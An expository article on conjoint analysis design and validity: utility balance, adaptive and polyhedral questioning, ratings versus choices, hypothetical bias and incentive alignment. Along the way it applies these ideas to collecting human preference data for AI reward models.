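Some overlap may be useful with real people. Respondents in choice studies typically spend 12 to 15 seconds on a task after a few rounds of practice, according to Sawtooth Software. In one study with nine attributes, 85 percent of respondents' choices were consistent with attention to at most four levels. If someone insists on one brand and only one product on the screen has it, they will choose that product and reveal nothing about their other preferences. If all the products have that brand, they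 have to choose on other grounds.

### Utility balance and its limits

The design calculation needs P, which depends on the part-worths the study is supposed to estimate. Analysts used to avoid this circularity by assuming that all part-worths were zero. Huber and Zwerina (1996), in *The importance of utility balance in efficient choice designs*, showed that reasonable guesses at the part-worths lead to more efficient designs, because the analyst can use them to put options with similar utilities in the same comparison, which is called *utility balance*.

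Evenly matched pairs help because the information in an answer is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the predicted probability that the person picks the first option. This factor is 0.25 when P is 50 percent and about 0.05 when P is 95 percent. An evenly matched pair therefore carries about five times as much information as a pair that differs in the same features but whose answer the analyst can already predict with 95 percent confidence.

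Balance isn't enough, though, because two identical answers are perfectly balanced and comparing them reveals nothing. In the example, the better balanced of the two pairs is a cited, short answer against an uncited, long one. But a study that used only this pair would measure only the difference between the part-worths of citations and length, not their sum.

For a single numerical attribute, the most informative comparison can be one that most people answer the same way. Suppose two otherwise identical assistants differ in monthly price, and each extra dollar lowers utility by 0.1, as before. The information about the price effect is P(1 − P) times the square of the price difference, where P is the probability of choosing the cheaper assistant. With a $5 difference, 62 percent choose the cheaper assistant and the information is 5.9 units. The information peaks at about 44 units with a difference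 of about $24, where 92 percent choose the cheaper assistant, because up to that point the growth in the squared difference outweighs the fall in P(1 − P).

All these calculations also assume that noise is the same in every comparison. But people may answer a hard question more carefully, or give up and guess. Hauser and Toubia (2005), in *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis*, report one empirical example in which balanced questions produced response errors at least as large as those from an ordinary orthogonal design. If people answer near-ties more noisily, those questions provide less information than they should in theory.

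### Three ways of choosing the next question

Two options that one person values about equally may be an easy choice for another. Adaptive methods therefore use each respondent's earlier answers to choose later questions.

*Adaptive conjoint analysis* grew out of surveys with too many attributes. Sawtooth Software's *The ACA/Web v6.0 Technical Paper* (2007) traces it to a 1977 study for the US Department of Defense, in which about 1,300 young men judged military careers described by 12 attributes and 38 levels. They answered at terminals connected to a central computer by telephone, and the calls were costly, so the researchers had a strong reason to keep interviews short.

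The interview begins with direct questions. Respondents rate the levels of each attribute, and then rate how much the difference between their best and worst levels matters to them. The program turns these ratings into rough part-worths. It then shows pairs of partial profiles and asks which one the respondent prefers and how strongly. Sawtooth Software's *Choosing the Next Paired-Comparison Question* gives the rule for picking each pair:

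1. Find the attributes that have appeared together least often, and choose a set of them at random.
2. For each of these attributes, choose two levels that the respondent has rarely compared.
3. List every way of dividing the levels between two profiles, and keep the division that makes their estimated utilities most nearly equal.
4. Put the profiles on the left and right at random, and update the part-worths after the answer.

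With two attributes there are two possible divisions. If the current part-worths are 1.0 for citations and 0.5 for length, the program can ask people to compare a cited, long answer with an uncited, short one, a gap of 1.5, or a cited, short answer with an uncited, long one, a gap of 0.5. It picks the second pair because its gap is smaller. With five attributes it has 16 divisions to search, so it can get closer to a tie, but the questions become harder to read. Sawtooth Software recommends starting with two attributes and going up to three, because with more than three, confusion usually cancels the gain in efficiency.

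When questions adapt to earlier answers, an error in one answer changes which question comes next, so the questions are no longer independent of the errors. Hauser and Toubia found that this kind of adaptive balancing biases small part-worths upwards relative to large ones. A company might then spend too much on warmth and too little on citations, even after interviewing many people.

*Polyhedral methods* start from the set of all part-worths that are consistent with a person's answers so far. Suppose the part-worths for citations, length and warmth can't be negative and must add up to 100, a total that only sets the scale. Each possible combination is then a point in a triangle, and each choice the person makes rules out part of the triangle. If they prefer a cited, short, plain answer to an uncited, long, plain one, citations must be worth at least as much as length, and half of the triangle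 remains. Asking them to choose between a cited, short, plain answer and an uncited, long, warm one would be a worse first question, because it divides the triangle into a quarter and three quarters. If all points are equally likely, an average of 62.5 percent of the triangle would remain instead of 50 percent.

With more attributes, the triangle becomes a polyhedron, a many-sided solid. In the choice-based version that Toubia and colleagues describe, the program finds a central point of the polyhedron, encloses the polyhedron in an ellipsoid around that point, and takes the ellipsoid's longest axis as the direction in which the part-worths are most uncertain. This axis meets the polyhedron's surface at two points, each a possible list of part-worths. For each list, the program builds the profile that a person with those part-worths would like best within a fixed budget. These two profiles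 form the next question, which divides the polyhedron roughly in half across its longest direction. An earlier version also asked how strongly people preferred one profile to the other, so each answer supplied an equation that left only a thin slice of the polyhedron.

Here, balance instead means that the two profiles are equally likely to be chosen, based on the data the program has. The respondent may still strongly prefer one, in which case the question is informative without being hard to answer.

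With halving, one wrong answer permanently removes the true part-worths. If each answer is right 90 percent of the time, the chance that ten in a row are right is only 35 percent. Toubia and colleagues report that in early tests, adaptive choice questions improved accuracy when response error was small but not when it was large. Simulations by Toubia, Hauser and Simester (2003), in *Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, were most favourable to halving when people differed a lot and had large part-worths. Toubia, Hauser and Garcia (2007) replaced the hard cuts with probabilities, so that an answer makes some part-worths less likely but doesn't rule them out.

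*Adaptive choice-based conjoint* gives up some statistical efficiency on purpose. Respondents first build the product they would like, with prices attached to the features. Sawtooth Software's *How Concepts Are Chosen* describes how the program then generates variations on that product. The program draws the number of attributes to change (two to four works well in studies with eight or nine attributes), picks that many at random, gives each a new level, and discards duplicates and forbidden combinations. It then swaps levels between profiles wherever this raises D-efficiency without making the levels less balanced, and stops after about a second.

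Respondents go through these products a few at a time and mark each one as a possibility or not. If someone has rejected every product with a certain level, the program asks whether that level is unacceptable, and it may also ask whether any level is required. It suggests only rules that fit the earlier answers, since people asked outright tend to call a level unacceptable when they only dislike it. Finally, respondents choose among the remaining products in groups of three until one is left, and the screen greys out any attribute on which all three are the same.

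An orthogonal design would vary every attribute independently, which in theory makes it more efficient. But Sawtooth Software argues that people answer with less noise when fewer attributes change and the products are close to what they want. Sablotny-Wackershauser, Lichters and colleagues (2024), in *Crossing incentive alignment and adaptive designs in choice-based conjoint*, cite three studies in which the adaptive method predicted better than standard choice tasks.

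### The robustness of standard designs

A 2004 experiment by Johnson, Huber and Orme, published in Sawtooth Software conference proceedings in 2005, gives a reason to be wary of relying on theoretical efficiency. They divided 1,009 people into four groups and had them choose between laptops with nine attributes. Half the respondents got standard designs, and the rest got an early adaptive method (not the one with the build-your-own stage) that picked each new task to maximise D-efficiency for that respondent, based on their earlier ratings of the levels.

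By the method's own measure, the adaptive tasks with full profiles were twice as efficient as the standard ones, assuming the preliminary part-worths were right. But the adaptive design had a hit rate of 68 percent, compared with 71 percent for the standard design and 33 percent for guessing. With extra constraints on the order of the levels, both designs reached 70 percent. Respondents who saw the same task twice gave the same answer 70 percent of the time, so neither design left much obvious room for improvement.

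This seems to have happened because the preliminary part-worths were poor. Their average correlation with the final estimates was only about 0.45, partly because the researchers had assumed that all attributes were equally important. The tasks were therefore close to ideal for preferences that differed from the respondents' own. When the researchers recalculated efficiency with the final part-worths, the adaptive design's advantage shrank from 99 percent to 9 percent. Sawtooth sells adaptive software, so it had little reason to want this result. However, an earlier study by two of the same researchers had found that adaptive designs predicted market shares better.

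The experiment also compared full profiles with partial ones that showed four attributes at a time. Price accounted for 29 percent of total importance with full profiles and 18 percent with partial ones. The number of attributes people see at once can therefore change the estimated weights, and an efficiency measure that takes the weights as given can't detect this.

### Pairs that nobody designed

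Developers of reward models usually sample responses from language models rather than building them from attributes, and nothing keeps the features of these responses independent. A response that covers a question more fully will often be longer and have more headings and lists, so annotators who reward coverage also reward length and formatting without meaning to. The reward model is then trained on data similar to those from the study in which every cited answer was long.

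Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, examined what language models learned from such rewards in three settings. The rise in reward came largely from longer responses, and training with a reward for length alone reproduced most of the improvement over the starting models. The language models were small by current standards, but a larger reward model wouldn't solve the problem by itself, because the comparisons don't contain the missing information. The result also doesn't prove that annotators were wrong to prefer long answers, since testing that requires changing the length while holding the rest fixed.

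Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, made pairs in which one response had more of a single feature (length, list-like structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness), and compared how preference models and people ranked them. The models ranked the exaggerated response higher in more than 60 percent of cases, and their rankings differed from people's in about 40 percent. In training data, the five features had an average correlation of −0.12 with human choices and +0.36 with the rankings of a strong reward model.

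They then added edited pairs to the training data as a remedy, with the unexaggerated response marked as better. Disagreement with people fell modestly, from 39.4 to 32.5 percent. But a developer must already suspect a feature before editing it, just as a conjoint analyst must think of an attribute before putting it on the cards.

*RATE* (2024), by Reber, Richardson and colleagues, offers a partial solution to the old problem that editing one feature of a text tends to change others. A language model rewrites a response to change the feature, then rewrites the result to change it back. The researchers compare the rewards of the two rewrites and leave out the original. Both texts have been through the rewriting model, so the side effects of rewriting largely cancel.

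Design theory can also help choose which pairs annotators should judge. In *Active Reward Modeling* (2025), Shen, Sun and Ton treat the output of a reward model's second-to-last layer as a list of attributes. The reward is a weighted sum of these attributes, so the information matrix has the same form as in a conjoint study, and the program can pick the pairs that add most to it. These pairs differ widely in the attributes but only moderately in reward. The researchers found this method more effective and more stable than other selection methods across several models and datasets. Comparing responses to different prompts, which annotators don't usually do, made labelling even more efficient.

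The laptop experiment suggests caution. Its adaptive tasks came from preliminary part-worths, and these attributes and rewards likewise come from a model that is still learning, so pairs that seem informative may not be. A developer who simply picks the pairs with predicted probabilities nearest to 50 percent will also include some on which people really are divided or indifferent. Another judgement on those pairs adds much less than one on a pair whose prediction is near 50 percent because the model hasn't learned what people prefer.

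## Do ratings, rankings or choices predict best?

People can rate profiles, rank them from best to worst or choose between them. Researchers have compared these formats by fitting a model to each kind of answer and testing it on holdout tasks. Choices have predicted slightly better more often than ratings or rankings have. But how carefully people answer can matter more than the format, and part of the advantage can come from the holdout tasks, which are usually choices too.

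### Why the early comparisons were ties

In 1992 Elrod, Louviere and Davey had students judge rental apartments that differed in rent, number of bedrooms, distance to the university and safety. They fitted three models to ratings and four logit models to choices, then predicted what share of students would choose each apartment, rather than each student's own choice. Neither approach was consistently better. Oliphant and three co-authors got much the same result that year with road-service insurance, which varied in brand, price and eight optional benefits.

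Krieger, Green and Umesh reviewed both studies in *Effect of Level of Disaggregation on Conjoint Cross Validations* (1998) and argued that the choice of attributes made a tie likely. Nearly everyone prefers lower rent and a safer street. Conjoint analysts call an attribute *monotonic* when people agree on the order of its levels, and even crude weights predict most choices between options described by such attributes.

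The running example shows why. Suppose everyone prefers cited to uncited answers, long to short and warm to plain. The eight possible answers form 28 pairs, and in 19 of these one answer is at least as good as the other on every feature. Any positive part-worths predict the same winner in those 19 pairs. If the analyst also knows that citations matter more than length, and length more than warmth, only one pair is still undecided. It sets a cited, short, plain answer against an uncited, long, warm one. Two formats could therefore give quite different part-worths yet disagree only on that pair.

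Monotonic attributes also hide differences between people. The insurance study compared ratings models fitted to each individual with a choice model fitted to everyone's pooled data, and pooling loses little accuracy when everyone wants the same things. To study people whose preferences differ, Krieger and colleagues asked 128 business students about sporty cars with six attributes. Only price and fuel consumption were monotonic; the others included colour and make. For the holdout task, the students divided 100 points among four cars at a time, according to how likely they were to choose each.

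A regression on each student's own ratings was among the best of the six models, and a single regression on everyone's ratings was the worst. None of the six used choices, so the study can't show which format predicts best. It does suggest that the 1992 insurance result depended on the product, and that a fair comparison should pool people's data to the same degree for each format.

### Later comparisons

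In *Ratings based versus choice-based latent class conjoint models*, Vriens, Oppewal and Wedel (1998) grouped respondents with similar tastes into segments for both ratings and choices, and controlled for which task came first. Choices clearly predicted better than ratings, both by segment and for the whole sample.

Karniouchina, Moore and colleagues (2009), in *Issues in the use of ratings-based versus choice-based conjoint analysis*, found a smaller advantage for choices, which gave slightly higher hit rates for individuals. But the formats predicted shares equally well as long as the option to keep shopping was left out, and the two kinds of model predicted that similar products would win the largest shares. The researchers still recommended choices with hierarchical Bayes, partly because a choice model makes it easier to predict how a market will grow or how competitors will react.

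Baier, Pełka and colleagues (2016), in *TCA/HB Compared to CBC/HB for Predicting Choices Among Multi-Attributed Products*, used hierarchical Bayes for both formats. Their respondents were students at two universities near the German–Polish border, and the colas they judged varied in brand, flavour, calories, caffeine, price and bottle size. One group in each country sorted descriptions of 25 colas. Another made 18 choices, each between four colas and the option of buying none. Each group had between 169 and 225 students, and all finished with the same eight holdout choices.

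| Hit rate on holdout choices | Sorting | Choices |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, leaving out "none" answers | 64.8% | 72.6% |
| Germany, all answers | 45.6% | 71.0% |
| Poland, leaving out "none" answers | 37.8% | 32.3% |
| Poland, all answers | 33.9% | 33.5% |

Choices won in Germany, while sorting did a little better in Poland. The gap between the countries is far larger than the gap between the formats, at 27 points for sorting and 40 for choices. Baier and colleagues put this down to careless answers. About 10 percent of the Polish students were visibly cheating, for example by always picking the first cola, compared with about 5 percent of the Germans. They concluded that market researchers would gain more from motivating respondents than from better estimation. (The sorting task was offline and the choice task online, so even the German gap may not be entirely due to the format.)

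Baier and colleagues also list seven earlier comparisons, including Moore's from 2004, as evidence that choices do better in many cases. But the list includes both 1992 studies, which Krieger and colleagues describe as ties, so the overall record favours choices by less than the length of the list suggests.

### Are the formats only differently noisy?

If people answer one format more erratically than another, its part-worths will be smaller even though people's values are the same. Louviere, Fox and Moore (1993), in *Cross-task validity comparisons of stated preference choice models*, tested whether this explained all the differences between several ways of measuring preferences. They found that it did, since every format gave the same part-worths up to a common multiplier. Three of the measures agreed even without a multiplier: the product people said they would buy next, the outcome of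 a purchase experiment, and whether they would consider a product at all.

Suppose one format gives part-worths of 1.0 for citations, 0.5 for length and 0.2 for warmth. Doubling the noise would halve all three. If a second format gives 0.5, 0.25 and 0.3, noise can't be the whole explanation, because warmth has gone from a fifth of the value of citations to three fifths.

To test this formally, the analyst fits a separate model to each dataset, which takes six part-worths in the example. The analyst then fits both datasets together with one set of three part-worths and a single multiplier. If these four numbers fit nearly as well as the six, there is no good evidence that the priorities differ. Hensher, Louviere and Swait (1999), in *Conjoint Preference Elicitation Methods in the Broader Context of Random Utility Theory*, insisted that researchers rule out a difference in noise before concluding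 that part-worths differ. They complained that marketing researchers had largely ignored the problem.

Noise can also make one format look like a worse predictor. An analyst who applies the scale of a noisy survey to a market where people choose more carefully will predict shares that are too even. Scale doesn't affect hit rates, because halving every part-worth leaves the same profile ranked first. Noise lowers hit rates only by making the estimates less precise.

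However, some differences between formats remain after any rescaling. Karniouchina and colleagues found that brand tended to count for more in ratings and price for more in choices, which they called a compatibility effect. People can easily compare two prices side by side, while a brand name has associations that they can judge without seeing another brand. Vriens and colleagues also found substantial differences in the relative importance of attributes. They linked these to the *prominence hypothesis*, which holds that people give the most important attribute extra weight when they have to choose.

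The cola study shows the same pattern for price. In Germany, price was 37 percent as important as flavour when students chose, but 10 percent as important when they sorted. In Poland the figures were 73 and 38 percent. The researchers constrained the price effects when they analysed the sorting data, which may explain part of the difference. A common multiplier on all the effects can't explain it, because it would have left these ratios unchanged.

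Noise is a sensible first guess when two formats disagree, but it seems not to explain disagreements about price. These disagreements can distort estimates of willingness to pay, which have the price effect in their denominator. If ratings halve the weight of price relative to everything else, a citation habit worth $10 a month in a choice study will appear to be worth $20 in a ratings study.

### Holdout tasks that favour one format

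The difference between the two German rows of the table comes entirely from the holdout task. Students who only sorted colas never had a chance to reject them all, so the model fitted to their answers can't predict "none", and every "none" in the holdout tasks counts as a miss. The two hit rates imply that these students chose no cola in about 30 percent of those tasks. Counting those answers widens the lead of choices from 8 points to 25. Baier and colleagues consider the smaller gap the fair one.

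Leaving out "none" doesn't remove every advantage of a model fitted to choices, though. If people give price extra weight whenever they see several options side by side, they will do so in a holdout choice too. The model will then predict the holdout choices better, whether or not price matters that much to them in a shop.

The bias can also go the other way. Krieger and colleagues' holdout task, in which students divided 100 points among four cars, was close to a rating. Each student also seems to have judged the same 32 cars in the holdout task and in the ratings used for fitting, which would help models built on that student's own ratings. A test on real purchases would be more neutral, and a later section covers such studies.

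### Asking people directly

The simplest alternative to these formats is a *self-explicated* model, in which people say how desirable each level is and how important each attribute is. In the car study, the students rated each level from 0 to 10 and then divided 100 points among the six attributes. To score an option, the analyst multiplies the rating of each of its levels by the attribute's points and adds up the results. Suppose someone gives 50 points to citations, 30 to length and 20 to tone, and rates cited sources 10, short answers 4 and a plain tone 6. A cited, short, plain answer then scores 500 + 120 + 120 = 740.

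Answers to direct questions often predict well, even though conjoint analysis exists largely because its inventors thought such answers unreliable. In the car study, they predicted less accurately than a regression on each student's ratings, but more accurately than the models that pooled students into segments. A hybrid model that combined the direct answers with ratings of only 16 cars was about as accurate as the regression on all 32.

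Sattler and Hensel-Börner (2007), in *A Comparison of Conjoint Measurement with Self-Explicated Approaches*, note that empirical studies have often failed to find conjoint analysis more valid than direct questions. They cite, among other work, a 1997 study in which Srinivasan and Park asked people directly about all the attributes, then ran a full-profile conjoint study on the ones each person cared about most. The direct answers alone predicted slightly better than the two sources combined, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. Because direct questions take less time and money, conjoint analysis is of doubtful value if it predicts no better.

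Direct questions seem to work less well when there are many attributes. In *A Comparison of Conjoint Methods When There Are Many Attributes* (1999), Pullman, Dodson and Moore described national parks by 17 attributes with 56 levels in total, and randomly assigned people to one of four methods. Rating full profiles predicted best, which surprised the researchers because each profile was so long. Full profiles limited to the eight attributes each person had called most important came second. Adaptive conjoint analysis and a hybrid model, which both rely on direct answers, did worse on most measures.

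The methods' accuracy depended more on the importance of attributes than on the desirability of levels. Pullman and colleagues inferred that people couldn't report importance accurately for so many attributes. Their inference supports using whole profiles to correct the weights, as hybrid methods do.

In a large national study, *The Effectiveness of Alternative Preference Elicitation Procedures in Predicting Choice* (1993), Huber, Wittink and colleagues found that models combining several kinds of answers consistently predicted choices better than models based on one kind. The most accurate model used direct ratings, graded comparisons of pairs and ratings of full profiles. One reason may be that each task brings out something different. Ratings of full profiles also predicted choices better after people had practiced on the other tasks. Adaptive conjoint analysis beat full profiles only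 when respondents hadn't had that practice.

### Getting more out of each question

When a person picks the best of four profiles, the analyst learns the result of only three of the six possible pairs. *Best–worst scaling*, which Louviere invented in 1987, also asks for the worst. If someone marks A as best and D as worst, the analyst knows the result of every pair except B against C. With five options, the analyst learns seven of the ten pairs, compared with four from the best alone. The extra answer takes little effort, since the respondent has already read all the profiles.

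The method has several versions. Marketing researchers often use it for plain lists, such as slogans or policy goals, where ratings tend to make everything look quite important. Health researchers more often show one profile and ask for its best and worst feature, which suits older people who have trouble comparing several whole profiles. The usual analysis assumes that people use the same weights to reject options as to choose them, but some evidence suggests that in certain settings they don't. The logit model also gives different results when working from the bottom up than from the top down, a problem it has with rankings too.

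A *graded comparison* asks how much better the preferred option is. Someone who chooses a cited, short answer over an uncited, long one shows only that they value citations more than length. If they also say it is 4 points better, a regression can treat the difference between the two part-worths as roughly 4. But as with ratings, one person's 4 may be another person's 2.

### Ratings and comparisons of AI answers

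Developers of reward models mostly collect comparisons. Ratings often end up as supplementary data, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that comparisons are simple and fit naturally into models of choice. That convenience is a reasonable motive for collecting comparisons, but it isn't evidence that they predict better than ratings.

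In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) ran what they describe as the first comparison on matched data. Annotators saw a prompt with two responses and rated each on a five-point scale for helpfulness and four other qualities. They then said which response was better, and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. They couldn't declare a tie, but they could reject both responses. Three to five people judged most pairs.

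The two kinds of judgement mostly agreed. The graded preference correlated at 0.90 with the difference between the two helpfulness ratings. But when both responses had the same rating, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5 percent of cases, so the comparisons picked up differences that a five-point scale was too coarse to show.

The researchers trained one type of reward model to predict the helpfulness ratings by regression, and another on the comparisons with the two-option logit formula. They tried three ways of handling the grades:

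- The regular version ignores them.
- The margin version demands a larger lead for a stronger preference, by subtracting 1, 2 or 3 from the difference in rewards before it computes the penalty.
- The scaled version multiplies the penalty by 1, 2 or 3, which is like counting a "much better" pair three times.

If the model scores the preferred response 0.4 above the other, the penalties are:

| Version | "Slightly better" | "Much better" |
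|---|---|---|
| Regular | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Margin | 1.04 | 2.67 |
| Scaled | 0.51 | 1.54 |

All the models started from the same 70-billion-parameter language model. The test was RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with one response marked as better.

| Training data and method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings, regression | 93.0% |
| Comparisons, regular | 91.5% |
| Comparisons, margin | 91.5% |
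| Comparisons, scaled | 92.7% |
| Ratings first, then scaled comparisons | 93.7% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the format hardly matters as long as the model uses all the information in the answers. The ratings model and the scaled comparisons differ by 0.3 points, which is too little to rank them. Comparisons without grades tied for last place, which is more striking because RewardBench itself consists of pairs and, judging by the conjoint experiments, should have favoured them. They still scored higher than the ratings model on mathematics and coding, with 97.9 percent against 95.8, and scored lower mainly on safety and on telling good answers from very good ones.

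Training on ratings and then on scaled comparisons worked best, just as a mixture of tasks predicted choices best in the 1993 study. Extrapolating from the first model to the second raised accuracy further, to 94.1 percent. In the team's early experiments, converting ratings into comparisons was a poor substitute for collecting comparisons directly. The team suspects that people have different expectations when they rate responses one at a time. Extra information didn't always help. A model trained to write out the annotators' reasons before naming a winner reached 88.1 percent, while one trained to name only the winner reached 90.0 percent.

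As in the cola study, the quality of the answers mattered more than the format. Wang and colleagues report that on the hardest chat questions in RewardBench, models trained on three older datasets scored below 60 percent, while a model of the same size trained on the HelpSteer2 ratings scored above 80. They attribute the gap to noisy labels, though the datasets also contained different prompts and responses. Their own comparisons needed cleaning too. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the raw judgements scored 0.49, which rose to 0.88 after the team set aside outlying judgements and dropped the pairs on which annotators were still split.

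The holdout problem reappears in a different form. Some of the hard chat questions use human judgements as the correct answer, and others use GPT-4's. The team's best model was within 2.2 points of a leading rival on the questions with human answers, but 11 to 19 points behind on those with GPT-4's. The rival's training data apparently included judgements from GPT-4, so it had been trained on the same model's judgements that it was then tested against.

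Higher accuracy on such a test doesn't guarantee a better assistant. The grades had improved the reward model, but most of that gain disappeared when the team trained assistants directly on the comparisons. The scaled version scored 52.9 on one automated benchmark and the regular version 52.8, with a margin of error of more than two points.

Ratings have an advantage in filtering training data that accuracy figures don't measure. The regression model's scores stay close to a 0-to-4 scale, where 4 means perfectly helpful, so a developer can discard every training example that scores below some threshold. The rewards from the team's best comparison model ranged from −33.5 to 2.65 and could be interpreted only by comparing them with the rewards for other responses to the same prompt.

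## Do study answers predict what people do when it matters?

Most of the holdout tasks described so far were extra questions in the same survey. A model that predicts the answers has captured something stable about how people respond to the survey, but they may choose differently when they have to pay for a product or take a medicine. *How well do discrete choice experiments predict health choices?* (Quaife, Terris-Prestholt and colleagues, 2018) calls the gap between people's preferences in a choice experiment and in real life *hypothetical bias*. It cites research, mostly on transport, in which estimates of the median bias in willingness to pay range from 25 to 300 percent.

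Readers can easily mistake a prediction of survey answers for a prediction of behaviour. In *Are Healthcare Choices Predictable?*, de Bekker-Grob, Swait and colleagues (2019) surveyed about 2,500 older people in the Netherlands on flu vaccination and bowel cancer screening. Their most successful design and model correctly predicted 93.6 percent of vaccination choices and 97.1 percent of screening choices, but these choices were answers to one more survey question, which imitated the decision that Dutch patients face. The researchers acknowledge this and regard the test as a minimum requirement, since a method that fails it will also fail on real behaviour.

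The screening figure is also less impressive than it looks. In that group 92.9 percent of respondents accepted screening, so predicting that everyone would accept would have been almost as accurate as the model. Only 61 percent accepted vaccination, and the model did much better than that simple prediction. However, it also used data on whether each person had had a flu jab the year before and how they felt about vaccination in general. A model that used only the vaccine's features scored 51.5 percent, about the same as random guessing.

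De Bekker-Grob, Donkers and colleagues (2020), in *Can healthcare choice be predicted using stated preference data?*, compared survey answers with actual flu vaccinations. Their models predicted 91 percent of individual decisions correctly. Of the 377 people they followed, 49 did not do what they had said they would. Interviews with people from this group pointed to factors such as social support, planning and practical barriers, which are hard to include on a card describing a vaccine.

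### Making answers count

*Incentive alignment* means giving respondents real consequences that depend on their answers. Ding, Grewal and Liechty (2005), in *Incentive-Aligned Conjoint Analysis*, tested this with diners in a Chinese restaurant, who made a series of choices between dinner specials. Some answered hypothetically, while others knew that they would receive one of the meals they chose and pay for it. Afterwards, they all picked from a list of 20 specials or took none. The model fitted to hypothetical answers predicted this choice for 26 percent of diners, compared with 48 percent for the model fitted to answers with consequences. Guessing would be right about 5 percent of the time.

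The restaurant experiment used the *direct mechanism*, in which researchers draw one of the choice tasks at random and the respondent gets whatever they picked in it, at the price shown. Any task could be the one drawn, so a careless answer might leave the respondent with a dinner they don't want. But researchers must be able to supply every profile they show, which a restaurant can do and a laptop maker with nine attributes to vary probably can't.

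The *willingness-to-pay mechanism*, which Ding introduced in 2007, needs only one real product. The researchers estimate the respondent's part-worths from the survey, calculate what the product is worth to that person, and draw a price at random. If the price is no higher than this value, the respondent buys the product at the drawn price. Otherwise they keep their money.

Suppose a subscription to an AI assistant is worth $15 a month to someone. If their answers overstate this as $25 and the drawn price is $20, they overpay by $5. If their answers understate it as $8 and the drawn price is $10, they miss a bargain. Honest answers avoid both mistakes, because the answers determine whether the person buys but not the price.

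In the *rank-order mechanism*, which Dong, Ding and Huber proposed in 2010, researchers keep a secret list of at least two products. They use each respondent's part-worths to rank the list, then give the respondent the top product. The secrecy matters because a respondent who knew that every laptop on the list had the same screen could ignore screens when answering.

Sablotny-Wackershauser and colleagues prefer the direct mechanism where it is feasible. With the other two, the reward depends on what a statistical model estimates from the answers, so an error in the estimates can give people the wrong product. The reward may also arrive long after the survey. If respondents can't tell how their answers affect the reward, they may have less reason to answer carefully.

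Researchers can also attach consequences to a full ranking. In a method from Lusk and colleagues, someone who ranks six products receives one of them by lottery, with chances of 6/21 for the product ranked first, 5/21 for the second and so on down to 1/21 for the last. Swapping two products in the ranking swaps their chances, so people get the best odds by ranking the products in the order they actually prefer them.

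### How much do incentives help?

Sablotny-Wackershauser and colleagues collected 18 earlier comparisons of choice-based conjoint with and without incentives. The relative change in hit rate ranged from a loss of 1 percent to a gain of 343 percent. Some of the comparisons were:

| Product | Average people per group | Hypothetical | With incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital cameras | 23 | 14% or 21% | 62% |
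| Chinese dinners | 27 | 26% | 48% |
| Film streaming, one of four comparisons | 33 | 90% | 89% |
| Camcorders, tested two weeks later | 53 | 32% | 32% |
| Tablets, one of two comparisons | 101 | 63% | 75% |
| Smartwatches | 263 | 24% | 33% |
| Music streaming | 478 | 49% | 59% |

Fourteen of the 18 comparisons had fewer than 60 people per group. The restaurant comparison had about 27 diners per group, so the rise in correct predictions from 26 to 48 percent was a rise from roughly 7 correct predictions to 13. A conventional 95 percent interval for the difference runs from a loss of 3 percentage points to a gain of 47.

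The record gain of 343 percent is even less reliable. The camera study had two hypothetical groups, one with a low fixed payment and one with a high fixed payment, and their hit rates were 14 and 21 percent. The groups were so small that this is a difference of about two people, but the gain from incentives is 343 percent when measured against the first group and 195 percent against the second.

The four comparisons with more than 100 people per group are a better guide, and their gains are much closer together, between 9 and 15 percentage points. But in the tablet study, which supplied two of the four, respondents earned money when the model predicted their holdout choices. This rewards people for being predictable, which isn't quite the same as being honest. In the music study, the researchers described a purchase mechanism to respondents but never carried it out.

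It therefore seems more reasonable to expect a gain of around 10 points than the near-doubling in the restaurant. An easy holdout choice also leaves less room to improve. In the film-streaming comparison that shows no gain, people chose among three options and the hypothetical model already predicted 90 percent of their choices.

### Incentives combined with adaptive questions

Adaptive choice-based conjoint, which tailors later questions to earlier answers, can also improve predictions. Sablotny-Wackershauser and colleagues asked whether incentives would still help once the questions were adaptive. They had reason to doubt it, because earlier researchers had found little or no further gain when they combined incentives with realistic pictures, a game format or an extra question about buying.

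In the first of their four experiments, 278 people designed or chose pizza menus in a laboratory. Everyone left with a voucher for a pizza and the rest of a €15 budget in cash. In the group with incentives and standard questions, a virtual coin toss decided whether the voucher came from one of the 17 conjoint choices or from the holdout task, a choice between 16 menus. People in the hypothetical group always received their holdout choice. So the holdout choice had real consequences in every group, but the conjoint answers had them only in the groups with incentives.

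The PlayStation and food-processor experiments used lotteries because the products were too expensive to give to everyone. In the food-processor experiment, each participant had a 1 in 30 chance of winning a bundle plus whatever was left of €400 after paying for it. The fitness-tracker experiment used the rank-order mechanism, with a 1 percent chance of winning.

| Hit rate on real choices | Standard, hypothetical | Standard, incentives | Adaptive, hypothetical | Adaptive, incentives |
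|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza menus | not tested | 22% | 33% | 49% |
| PlayStation bundles | not tested | 49% | 44% | 57% |
| Food processors, average of three tasks | 23% | 32% | 38% | 46% |
| Fitness trackers | not tested | not tested | 36% | 45% |

Only the food-processor experiment tested all four combinations of question method and incentives, with 100 to 110 people in each. Incentives added about 10 points to the standard method and 8 to the adaptive one, so most of their benefit remained when the questions were adaptive. Adaptive questions added more than incentives did, 15 points without incentives and 13 with them. A company that can't give products away can apparently get at least as much improvement from adaptive questions.

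Incentives helped less on other measures. With incentives, the average correlation between people's predicted and actual rankings of six food processors rose from 0.29 to 0.31 for standard questions and fell from 0.42 to 0.41 for adaptive ones. The models also predicted the choice shares of a separate group who had taken no conjoint survey. With standard questions, incentives improved these predictions in three tasks and worsened them in two.

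The methods that predicted better also took longer. People with incentives spent about 5 percent longer on each task, averaged over the four experiments, and the increase was largest when they were building their ideal product. Adaptive interviews took much longer overall than standard ones, and adaptive interviews with incentives took longest. In three of the four experiments, people with incentives also went through more products in the adaptive screening stage.

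All this suggests people thought harder. But incentives had no statistically reliable effect on scale, so the extra thought didn't clearly make choices more consistent. Adaptive questions raised scale by about 50 percent.

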